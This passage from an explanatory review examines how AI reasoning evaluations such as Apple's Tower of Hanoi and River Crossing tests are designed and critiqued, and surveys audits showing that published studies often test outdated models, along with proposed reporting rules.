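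Most of the tests compared a reasoning model with a similar model that answers directly: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Shojaee and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. They took 25 answers from each model at each size, allowed no tools, and gave the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A program replayed the moves, and one illegal move meant the whole answer was marked wrong.

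On small puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size every model scored zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

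### Output limits and impossible crossings

The first published comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), is dated 10 June. "C. Opus" is Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, and Alex Lawsen listed his affiliation as Open Philanthropy, a funder.

The best objection concerned River Crossing. The test included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that held only three people. These puzzles have no solution, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. The objection was correct, and they have since dropped those puzzles.

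Opus and Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models' output limits. They assumed that a model had to rewrite the whole sequence of moves at every step, which makes the number of tokens grow with the square of the number of moves. But Apple's prompt required one complete list in the final answer and one for each solution the model explored in its reasoning, so a model that explores a single solution writes the list twice. The table compares the estimates, allowing a fairly generous ten tokens per move for the two lists, where their formula uses five.

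| Disks | Moves | Tokens for two lists | Tokens by the comment's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 2,540 | 80,645 |
| 8 | 255 | 5,100 | 325,125 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 20,460 | about 5 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 81,900 | about 84 million |
| 15 | 32,767 | 655,340 | about 5 billion |

If the formula were right, no model could have solved even the seven-disk puzzle within 64,000 tokens, yet 18% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to the eight-disk puzzle were correct. By the two-list estimate, the length of the answer becomes a problem at around 12 disks. So the objection holds for the largest puzzles but not for those with eight to ten disks, where accuracy had already collapsed. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the tests with more than 12 disks.

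The length of an answer can matter even when it would fit within the token limit. Lawrence Chan, of the evaluation group METR, reran the Hanoi test for a post called *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through them. This is a simple explanation for the drop in reasoning on larger puzzles. It may also explain why the same model got more than 100 moves right with 10 disks but went wrong within the first 50 with 12.

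Opus and Lawsen then changed the task by asking several models for a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They reported "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but did not give the number of trials and admitted that there were too few for a firm result. Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models had very probably seen such programs in training. Writing the program shows that a model can state the algorithm, whereas Apple had tested whether it could carry the algorithm out. The difference hardly matters to a customer whose chatbot can run the program.

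The Decoder reports that Lawsen called the comment a joke filled with errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying that he had intended it as obvious satire but discovered that it looked much like the papers reviewers regularly receive. Some readers were still taking it at face value months later. Shin (2025), who had presented it to a machine-learning journal club as the work of Anthropic researchers, published a correction in November. Opus and Lawsen also made mistakes beyond the formula itself. At 64,000 tokens the formula allows six disks, not the "7–8" they derived from it, and their reference list gives Apple's paper the catalogue number of a different paper.

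The six-pair crossings were impossible, so the objection to them was valid even though it was made as a joke. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, emphasized that it was a joke and judged that Apple's conclusions still looked basically correct.

### Apple's reply

In the current version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answer their critics on output limits by pointing out that the first wrong move usually comes early. With eight disks, it comes at around move 40 or 50 of 255, when most of the tokens are still unused, so the limit can't be the cause at this size.

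Another objection was that language models normally pick each token partly at random, so a long list gives them many chances to make a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting that makes the software always pick the highest-scoring token. The model now failed completely at eight disks, compared with nine under normal sampling, so random picking is not the main cause. Errors could still have accumulated over a long answer, as in LeCun's formula, because the highest-scoring token can be wrong. The experiment also provides less evidence than it seems to, because repeated attempts at the same puzzle come out nearly identical at temperature zero, so each size gives roughly one independent result.

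Shojaee and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from short puzzles. Most models failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and Checker Jumping with four pieces of each colour, which takes 24. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in thinking mode, almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31. Neither output limits nor impossible puzzles can explain the failures on the shorter puzzles. They suspect that the models had seen few River Crossing examples in training. If so, the size at which a model's accuracy collapses depends on its training data as well as on the puzzle.

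They had also found that giving a model the Hanoi algorithm didn't help, and they now report the same for Checker Jumping. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because the Checker Jumping pseudocode only describes a general trial-and-error search, in which the solver tries each possible move and backs up when stuck. It doesn't specify which move is right, so a model that follows it has nearly as much work to do as before. The Hanoi pseudocode does determine every move, so the models' failure to benefit from it shows that they have trouble executing a long procedure in one answer.

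### One move at a time

If the length of the answer caused the collapse, dividing the puzzle into short answers should prevent it. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each prompt from the position the model had reached. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

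The same researchers used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because a boat for four holds two pairs. One pair can therefore ferry all the others across, and every actor always has their own agent at hand. This plan takes 197 crossings but requires no search. Gemini had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the plan won't work. It had little trouble with boats for two, the kind Apple used with three pairs, so the failure in Apple's test did not carry over to Gemini.

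In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) went further and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make each Hanoi move through a tool. The tool blocked illegal moves and returned the new position, so the models no longer had to keep track of the disks. The models collapsed at smaller puzzle sizes than when they wrote the whole list of moves at once, and they often repeated the same moves in a loop. The researchers ran each test only once, so the exact sizes are unreliable. They also repeated the comment's token formula, although in their own tests of complete lists, with up to eight disks, no answer reached a limit of 30,000 tokens.

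A more elaborate set-up did work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning, to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier history. The system threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept asking the model for the same move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

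Voting helps because a wrong move rarely gets several votes ahead when errors are independent. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative. The right move reaches a lead of k votes first with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). If one vote in a thousand is wrong and k is 3, the wrong move wins about once in a billion steps, and the whole run has about a 99.9% chance of being faultless. With only one vote per move, that chance would be practically zero. Real errors are not fully independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

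These results are fairly consistent with each other. Apple supplied the strategy but asked for the whole list of moves at once, and the models failed. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for short answers but reused Apple's standard prompt, which contains no strategy, and Gemini failed. Meyerson and colleagues combined the strategy with one-move answers and voting, and their system succeeded. The three groups used different models, so this is not a controlled comparison, and nobody has shown whether the strategy, the one-move answers or the voting matters most. But the success shows that failing to write a long list is weak evidence that a model can't make the individual moves.

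### Performance and competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion. Someone who loses track of a long sentence when tired still knows the grammar. A test of an AI system measures performance, and the tester has to infer the ability behind it.

A wrong list of Tower of Hanoi moves can have several causes. The model may lack the method, may choose the right move but record the new position wrongly, or may write a careless answer because the task is long. Researchers can design tests that separate these causes. *LEAD* (2026), a later study of Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, supplies the best strategy and requires the model to write the position after every move, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from an error in recording the position. Meyerson and colleagues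 likewise distinguish insight (working out how to solve a task) from execution. Because their prompt contained the strategy, the million correct moves they report are evidence only of execution.

The distinction can also become an excuse, since someone defending a model can attribute any failure to performance. The claim that a model has a hidden ability is worth taking seriously once someone finds a set-up in which the ability appears.

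A maxim associated with the writer Gwern Branwen is that prompting can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. This follows almost directly from Harding and Sharadin's standard, by which one reliable set-up is enough to show an ability. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, give social scientists similar advice and list four reasons why a model may fail: no language model can do the task, this particular model can't, its post-training makes it refuse or distort the answer, or the researcher's prompt does not bring the ability out. A researcher who concludes that no language model can do the task, when the real cause is the prompt, has overinterpreted the failure. Argyle and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, which is to keep rewriting prompts for a task that the model will never manage.

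The maxim is easy to apply too broadly. A success proves an ability only if the model did the work, so it isn't evidence if the prompt gave away the answer. Once 50 sensible set-ups have failed, the ability is probably absent or out of reach for most users.

### Questions chosen because a model fails them

Researchers can also produce a low score through their choice of questions. In adversarial collection, they keep questions because a particular model gets them wrong. Adversarial NLI, a 2020 benchmark, tests whether models can tell if one statement follows from another. People wrote its test questions to fool a model, and the researchers kept those that did.

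Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a researcher makes a new test from the 100 it got wrong. The model's score on the new test is 0% because of how the questions were chosen, although it scored 90% on the full set. A second model with the same overall accuracy but unrelated mistakes would score about 90% on the new test, which would look like a huge advance. Even the first model would probably score above zero on a second attempt, because some of its mistakes were due to chance.

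Adversarial tests are useful for finding weaknesses and for checking whether a later model still has them. These tests cannot show how often a model fails in ordinary use unless the researcher also reports how many questions people tried before finding the failures.

People can select whole tasks in the same way. Chan describes research that looks for simple problems that people can solve and language models can't. The best-known example is ARC-AGI, a set of abstract pattern puzzles. Adjustable puzzles raise a related issue. Any system with a finite output limit fails at some size of Tower of Hanoi, so Apple's researchers were certain to find a collapse if they added enough disks. They could learn about the models only from the size at which the collapse happened and the reason for it.

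### How far the set-up moves a score

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) measures how much the set-up matters. Project Euler is a collection of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing programs. The study estimates each system's 50% horizon, which is the time people take to solve problems that the system gets right half the time. The horizon was 0.56 hours for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting and 1.44 hours for an agent built on GPT-5. For xAI's Grok 4 Fast, it rose from 0.32 hours to 1.73 hours in a similar agent.

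A tester who used only the plain models would therefore have reported that both fail most problems that take people an hour, and that GPT-5 is better. With the agent software, both solve most of those problems and Grok does better. In the same data, the horizon of the best plain model doubled about every 75 days. At that rate, the agent software was equivalent to about three months of progress for GPT-5 and six for Grok. These are only two pairs, and some of the study's estimates have wide margins of error, so the effect could be quite different for other models or tasks.

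### What a convincing negative result needs

Testers should check that a right answer exists before they call a wrong answer a failure. For small puzzles, a search program can do this in seconds, and it would have caught the impossible crossings. For realistic tasks, testers can ask an expert to complete each one or see whether any system can. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, reports how many tasks in each category at least one model solved. The unsolved tasks may be very hard or faulty.

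Testers also need to vary the prompt, the amount of reasoning, and whether the task is given whole or in parts. If the claim is about AI products, they should allow the tools that customers have. Apple's researchers excluded tools to study the model's own reasoning. This choice is legitimate, but it limits the conclusion to models working without tools. Published studies often don't report such settings, so readers can't tell what the conclusion covers.

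A human baseline matters when someone treats the failure as a sign that AI lacks something people have. In Communications of the ACM's *a knockout blow for llms*, Marcus concedes that many people make mistakes with eight disks. Chan doubts that he could write out 1,023 moves without an error and says he would write a program instead. Neither remark reports a measurement of how people perform. In a fair comparison, people would write out the list of moves under the same conditions as the model, without a physical puzzle to look at. If most of them also failed at eight disks, the collapse would be poor evidence that the models lack human reasoning, though it would still matter to anyone who needs a flawless list.

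The hardest requirement to specify is how much elicitation is enough. A sensible minimum is to read the model's answers, which is how Chan found the notes about excessive length. A score of zero would not have revealed them. Testers should also confirm that the model succeeds on easy versions in the same format, as Apple's researchers did with small puzzles. Testers can then improve the prompts on one set of questions, measure the result on another, and report how much effort they made. The effort needed depends on the claim. An afternoon of prompting may be enough to support "our staff could not get this product to work", but "no one can get this model to do it" requires an effort closer to what the developer's own engineers would make.

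A claim about a fundamental limit needs still more support. Chan asks for a mathematical proof or a strong empirical trend, along with a reason the limit will persist when researchers try to overcome it. Results from four puzzles could not meet that standard. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* provides stronger evidence that long tasks remain difficult. It ran every model at a very high reasoning setting and gave credit for partial progress, but in October 2026 even the frontier models it tested still struggled. In the first 40 steps of longer runs, 50% of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 28% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Some repetition is normal, because programmers rerun tests after every change, so these figures alone don't measure how much effort was wasted.

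## How published studies word their findings, and proposed reporting rules

A well-run test can still mislead readers if the researchers used an old model and then wrote about "AI" in general. Bowman was among the first to describe this habit, in a May 2022 conference paper on underclaiming. Several researchers have since audited the literature to see how common it is, and some have proposed rules for authors.

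### Underclaiming

Bowman contrasts overclaiming, in which people exaggerate their own results, with underclaiming, in which they make AI look weaker than it is, often by playing down methods that others developed. An underclaim can rest entirely on sound experiments, as with the adversarial SQuAD results of 2017.

Bowman took a random sample of ten language-model analysis papers from NAACL 2021, a language technology conference. None covered a model newer than summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, which dates from autumn 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the publication of the analysis was nearly three years. At EMNLP, a similar conference later in 2021, it was two years.

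Bowman accepts that careful analysis takes time, and that researchers may pick an older model to reproduce earlier results. But the lag distorts any review of the literature, because the reviewer compares the successes of new systems with the weaknesses of old ones and may decide that the successes aren't real. Bowman also thinks the researchers who studied only BERT missed an easy opportunity to run nearly the same code on a newer model, DeBERTa. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa scored 96%.

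Bowman gives two reasons to worry about underclaiming, beyond the ordinary value of accuracy. One concerns harm that AI systems do now. Suppose a company is happy with a language model it uses to sort job applications, and researchers tell its managers that such models don't understand language. Because the managers can see that the tool works for them, they stop trusting the researchers and ignore a correct warning that the tool is biased against some applicants. Bowman offers no evidence that managers have reacted this way, but the mechanism is plausible because the people harmed by the bias are not the people who judge whether the tool works.

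Bowman's other reason concerns more capable future systems. He expected progress to bring upheaval in education, medicine and law, and he took seriously the possibility of catastrophic accidents with highly capable AI. Preparing for either takes years of technical and political work, and few people will start that work if experts tell them that recent progress is an illusion. He added that hype is also real and harmful, citing a 2018 paper that claimed machine translation had reached human parity.

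Bowman presented underclaiming mainly as an overreaction to hype. When he shared a draft on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, one reader agreed with his examples but not with this explanation. The reader argued that academics underclaim in many fields where there is no hype to combat, because a new method looks better next to a weak rival and a paper seems more useful if it solves a problem that existing methods can't. Authors also copy citations without checking whether they still apply. One of the papers Bowman criticised had cited an old failure and then presented a system meant to fix it, which is hard to explain as an attempt to dampen enthusiasm. Bowman conceded that his framing was "a little bit too charitable" to some of the authors.

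The right remedy depends on why authors underclaim, which is disputed. If the cause is misplaced modesty, a reminder may be enough to change what they write, but if they underclaim because a weak comparison helps them publish, an editor or reviewer has to require the change.

### The gap between tested models and the best available

Ten papers are too few to show how widespread the problem is. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates and kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. These papers covered medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and a large remaining group covered a mix of topics.

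To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. A statistical method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so two models' scores can be compared even if the models were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

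For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor calculated the gap in score between the best model publicly available at the time of the test and the highest-scoring model the paper tested. When GPT-4 was the best available model, a paper whose highest-scoring model was GPT-3.5 Turbo has a gap of 12.63 points, and a paper that tested GPT-4 has a gap of zero.

Among the 12,668 papers for which the gap could be calculated, the median was 10.45 points. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over most of the period, so the typical paper was roughly ten months of progress behind. About 17% of the papers tested the best model available. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year, so the models in published studies improved only about two-thirds as fast as the best available models.

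Gringras and Salahshoor name three sources of the mismatch between what a paper tested and what readers think it tested. The first is time, because stronger models come out before researchers run their tests. The second is tier, because developers often sell a cheaper, weaker version alongside the full model, and a researcher may test GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o is also available. The third is configuration, because many authors don't report details such as whether the model could reason or use tools.

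The 10.45 points reflect only time and tier. For each benchmark, Epoch uses the best score a model has achieved in any setting, so a paper that tested the best model with its reasoning switched off still has a gap of zero. To illustrate how much configuration can add to the gap, Gringras and Salahshoor multiply the effects of nine downgrades to a coding agent, which lowers its score from 80.8% to 9.9%. But six of these effects are estimates, and the other three also involve a change of model.

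Their figure for tier is also shaky. Among 4,014 papers that tested a model with a stronger sibling, the median gap between the siblings was 12.63 points. The gap had to be positive because they counted only papers with a stronger sibling. In 2,588 of these papers, the siblings were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. That pair qualified because the audit's dates put their releases exactly 90 days apart, the maximum allowed. OpenAI's release date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart, so the pair no longer qualifies and the median falls to 8.54.

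Gringras and Salahshoor obtained machine-readable full texts for about a quarter of the papers. Of the 524 that tested a reasoning model, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. In abstracts, which are all that many readers see, the figure was 2.2%. Only 18.4% of full texts gave the date of the test, and 1.2% reported every setting that applied to the model tested.

An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew a conclusion about AI or language models as a class, and the odds of such wording rose by 23% with each year of publication. Some of these conclusions may be justified, because Gringras and Salahshoor classified abstracts only by whether they made a class-level claim. A claim based on ten frontier models counts the same as one based on a single cheap model. In fields where they expected a comparison with people, 8.9% of papers had several faults at once: they tested a model at least 12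 points behind, either left out important settings or used only basic prompting, and drew a class-level conclusion without comparing the model with people.

If researchers used old models mainly to make AI look bad, papers with negative conclusions should show a larger gap than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor tested this and found no clear difference. The gap was 0.29 points smaller for negative papers, well within the margin of error, so it seems to be a general feature of the literature. It probably still weakens negative conclusions more, because they are less likely to hold for later models.

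### How reliable the audit is

Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model for most of the reading in *Frontier Lag*. They had planned to use OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini but switched to the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash. They used the model to determine from each paper's title and abstract whether to include the paper, which AI models its researchers had tested, and how broadly they had worded their conclusion.

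Two coders also labeled a sample by hand. A comparison of their labels with DeepSeek's for 231 papers showed that DeepSeek had missed about a quarter of the class-level conclusions. Correcting for this raised the estimate from about 42% to 52.5%. Using only one coder's labels would have given 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder, so "about half" is a fair summary.

They had more trouble deciding which model was the main one in a paper. Their agreement was 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which was below the minimum of 0.80 in their published plan. Under the plan, they should then have stopped, revised the coding scheme and checked it again. They adopted a mechanical rule, which takes the highest-scoring model in each paper, but never repeated the two-person check.

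Many researchers also report only that they tested "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor treat as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. They recorded GPT-3.5 or something older as the best model tested in 995 papers from 2025 and 2026, but only 207 of those papers name such a model. When they instead guessed the model from the paper's date, the median gap for the whole audit fell to 9.01 points.

The median gap depends most on the test dates. If a paper didn't give one, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming a year instead lowered the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points.

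Authors who state the date may be more careful in general and choose better models, in which case 3.52 is too low for the literature as a whole. The assumed dates may also be too late, which would make 10.45 too high. The median is positive under every assumption, so the typical paper trails the frontier, but the audit doesn't establish by how much. The 14.84-point figure is the most relevant for someone who reads a paper on the day it comes out, because it compares the tested model with the best one available that day.

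### Age in days, quarters and successors

Other auditors have used model age rather than capability scores. Model age is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) covers 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026, most of them on health. The median age of the newest model in each study was 474 days. The yearly median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026.

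Gabashvili also checked whether the developer of each tested model had released a successor by the time the study appeared. A successor was out for 69% of publications in 2023 and 97% in 2026. The share kept rising even in 2026, when the median age of tested models fell slightly. If developers release new models faster, tested models can therefore become more outdated even while their age holds steady.

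Slow peer review explains only part of the delay. For 545 journal articles, Gabashvili found the date the journal received the manuscript. By then, the newest model tested was a median of 299 days old, and publication took another 137 days. In 74% of the 538 articles whose tested model had an identifiable successor, the developer had already replaced that model when the manuscript arrived.

These histories also suggest that many tests took place earlier than *Frontier Lag* assumes. If a journal takes 137 days to publish a paper, a test done 180 days before publication leaves only about six weeks for analysis, writing and any earlier rejections. Many journal-length studies must take longer. This argument doesn't apply to preprints, which authors post online without peer review.

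Gabashvili looked for reasons why models were already old when studies were submitted. The models weren't clearly older in studies that used human judges than in automated ones, or in complicated evaluations than in simple ones. But Gabashvili couldn't tell what kind of judge the researchers had used in 60% of the studies compared. The trend over time is also less certain because nearly all the papers from 2023 and 2024 came from earlier literature reviews, while nearly all those from 2026 came from new searches.

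In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) analyzed 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research. About half named a model in the title or abstract whose release they could date. The mean lag between that release and publication grew from about four months (1.33 quarters) in early 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in the second quarter of 2026.

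Some of this growth in the lag was inevitable, because a model that gets no more updates ages by one quarter every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that the lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept studying the same mix of models as in 2023. Researchers did move to newer models, but only fast enough to offset about 56% of the ageing.

Randomised trials lagged most, 4.6 quarters more than ordinary studies. But the difference disappeared among papers on model families that developers were still updating. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials lag because of the models researchers choose, not because trials take a long time.

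Their method can't support this conclusion. If a paper named GPT-4, they used the date of the latest GPT-4 release before publication, regardless of when the researchers ran their test. Two papers from the same quarter that name only GPT-4 therefore have the same lag, even if one team finished its experiment two years before the other. But a slow trial of GPT-3.5 has a long lag because developers abandoned that family while the trial was under way. The comparison also rests on only 22 trials. The choice of model and the slowness of the research could both contribute to the lag.

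Iacono's audit is the smallest and most detailed. Iacono picked 40 studies by hand from the year to July 2026, aiming for variety, and published the coding for each one. The newest model in each study had a median age of 281 days overall, 395 in journal articles and 56 in preprints. But three preprints that appeared on the same day in July 2026 tested models between 455 and 722 days old. Only three of the 40 teams had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor model.

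| Audit | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 12,668 papers from several fields | Capability points behind the best public model at the stated or assumed test date | Median 10.45, growing by 4.07 a year |
| Gabashvili | 1,845 publications, mostly on health | Days from the newest model's release to publication | Median 474 |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775 medical papers that name a datable model | Quarters from the newest named model's release to publication | Mean rose from 1.33 to 6.08 |
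| Iacono | 40 hand-picked studies | Days from the newest model's release to publication | Median 281 |

In all four audits, the typical study describes a model that is no longer the newest. The three that report figures for preprints find that preprints test models closer to the frontier than journal articles do. The audits' numbers can't be converted into one another, because a model's age and its capability gap are different measures. A small model may be far behind the frontier on its release day, and an eight-month-old model may still be the most capable available. The two large medical samples give similar figures for 2026, of about a year and a half, but they probably share many papers and so don't confirm each other independently.

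The auditors also set different standards for naming a model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues accepted any version label, access date or technical setting in the title or abstract, and found that 68% of papers naming a model gave at least one. Iacono required a dated version or something as exact, and only 7 of 40 studies met that standard.

### Old models and wrong conclusions

Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a study doesn't become wrong because the model it tested is old. If researchers found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 gave dangerous advice about a drug, that remains true of GPT-3.5, and a newer model may give the same advice.

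None of the auditors reran the tests in the papers they collected, so they can't say whether 5% or 80% of the negative conclusions would change with a current model. The median gap of 10.45 points doesn't show this either, because the index summarises general ability and a particular failure may depend on something else. In some studies a better model would make no difference because the original model already scored nearly perfectly or the questions were faulty.

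Researchers can also have good reasons to test an old model. They may want to repeat an earlier experiment, or study the product that a hospital has approved and uses. Gabashvili warns against treating model age as a measure of quality, since that would discourage such work. The problem is a conclusion that covers more than the study tested, and an author can correct that without rerunning the study.

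### Three sets of rules

Bowman proposes, as a rule of thumb, that anyone who describes a model's failure on a test should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the current state of the art, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it. The rule applies to citing old results as well as reporting new ones. Bowman limits the rule to failures because later models are more likely to share an earlier model's successes than its failures.

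Gringras and Salahshoor offer a longer checklist, VERSIO-AI, which covers successes too. Its 13 items fall into four groups:

- which model the researchers tested, how they got access to it and when;
- why they chose that tier, whether their claim concerns frontier models or a cheaper class, and what they compared the model with;
- the reasoning setting, the amount of reasoning, tools, supporting software and prompts;
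- the sampling settings, the number of runs, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence.

They suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it omits any of three core items: the exact model version, the class of models the claim is about, and, for models that can reason, whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences.

Gringras and Salahshoor leave the test date out of this core, which is hard to defend. Fewer than a fifth of full texts report the date, and these omissions are the main reason their own estimate of the gap is so uncertain. Their separate specification for journals requires the date and the model version but leaves out the other two core items. They acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two versions.

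Iacono starts from the claim instead of the model. A paper may contain several claims that go out of date at different speeds, so authors should decide which ones need updating. The table lists the four types of claim, with invented examples.

| Type of claim | Example | How fast it dates | What authors should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | "Model A misses more tumours than model B" | Fast, after a major release | Date the claim, and retest if the conclusion may change |
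| Behaviour of a product | "The chatbot refuses questions about doses" | Fast, when the company changes the product | Report the full set-up and say what change would call for a new test |
| Error patterns and their causes | "The model copies mistakes from the patient's notes" | Varies, since a pattern may outlast the score | Retest typical failures |
| Effects on people and institutions | "Nurses check less carefully after using the tool" | Often slowly | Describe the model, and say whether the effect depends on its ability |

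Iacono has not tested this scheme, and two people might well sort the same claim differently. The example about nurses could belong in the first row if the nurses check less because the tool makes few mistakes. The scheme is still useful for showing why a single cut-off date for old studies would be a mistake. A reviewer who excluded every study of a model over a year old would throw out findings about nurses that may still hold.

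For claims that go out of date quickly and have serious consequences, Iacono recommends a "sentinel bridge". Before the study begins, researchers choose a small set of important cases. If a new model comes out before publication, they run it on those cases and publish the result next to the original. They also add a dated note listing relevant releases since the test, which takes little work and is possible even if they can't run the new models.

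Iacono suggests including difficult items and important failures among the cases. But if authors choose cases because the old model got them wrong, almost any new model will look like an improvement, for the same reason that adversarial tests exaggerate progress. Authors can avoid this by choosing the cases before anyone has seen the old model's answers, or by running both models on the same fresh cases.

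### One sentence under each set of rules

Suppose researchers test an imaginary model, Orla 3 Mini, in March 2026. They randomly select 200 medication lists from hospital records, all containing a dangerous drug interaction, and ask the model to find it. With reasoning off and no tools, Orla 3 Mini misses 78 interactions (39%), while pharmacists miss 12%. The model's developer already sells a much stronger model and releases Orla 4 Mini before the paper comes out. The researchers write in their abstract that "large language models cannot reliably detect dangerous drug interactions."

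| Rules | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|
| Bowman's rule | Orla 3 Mini, a small language model much weaker than the best available, missed 39% of dangerous drug interactions in randomly chosen hospital medication lists. |
| VERSIO-AI, three core items | With reasoning off, the low-cost model orla-3-mini-2025-06-10 missed 39% of dangerous drug interactions; this result concerns low-cost models only. |
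| Iacono's practices | In March 2026, orla-3-mini-2025-06-10 missed 39% of dangerous drug interactions with reasoning off and no tools; its successor, Orla 4 Mini, remains untested. |

All three versions replace "cannot" with a report of what one model did. Bowman's is the easiest for an outsider to understand because it states that the model was weak, but it has no date, so a reader in 2029 won't know what "the best available" refers to. The VERSIO-AI version identifies the model but omits the test date. Iacono's includes the date and the settings, but a doctor who has never heard of Orla 3 Mini can't tell that far better models existed.

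An author could combine them: "In March 2026, we tested Orla 3 Mini, a low-cost model much weaker than the best then available, on 200 hospital medication lists, with reasoning off and no tools. It missed 39% of dangerous drug interactions; pharmacists missed 12%." The exact version name can go in the methods section. A claim about language models in general would need more evidence than this one test.

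### What the rules would cost authors

The combined sentence is less striking than the original and 27 words longer, about a tenth of a 250-word abstract. If the reader on the Alignment Forum was right about why academics underclaim, many authors will not adopt the longer wording voluntarily, because a broad claim attracts more attention and makes their own solution look more necessary.

Journals could require the information, but existing rules have had mixed results. Under CONSORT-AI, a reporting standard for clinical trials of AI, authors should already state the version of the system. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a version or equivalent detail in the titles and abstracts of only half the randomised trials that named a model, against 83% of studies comparing several models. They didn't examine the methods sections, where some of the trials may have given it. Gringras and Salahshoor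 cite an audit of 159 papers in leading medical journals, in which 97% reported the model version but only 51% reported the date of the test.

Some authors can't report the exact version that the rules require, because a company may not tell users of its chatbot which version answered them. Iacono had this problem with the paper that proposes exact identification. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro helped to produce it through ChatGPT, which did not show the exact version. If journals rejected every paper without an exact identifier, they would lose many studies of the products that the public uses. They could instead accept the product name, the subscription and the dates of use when the company reveals nothing more.

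Retesting is by far the largest expense. An automated test may take an afternoon to repeat, while a study with expert judges or patients may need new funding and a new ethical review. Iacono thinks a full rerun after every model release would be costly and often unnecessary. Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to pay for access to current models, since otherwise only well-funded groups could study the most advanced ones. Earlier publication would also help. Gabashvili suggests releasing dated results, code and model outputs before formal review.

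Reporting the date, the model version and the reasoning setting brings the most benefit for the effort. Researchers know all three on the day of the test, or at least know what the product showed them, but nobody can reliably reconstruct them years later. A rerun can wait until someone needs to know whether the old result still holds, provided the researchers recorded enough for others to repeat the test.

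## Trials and observations of AI in use

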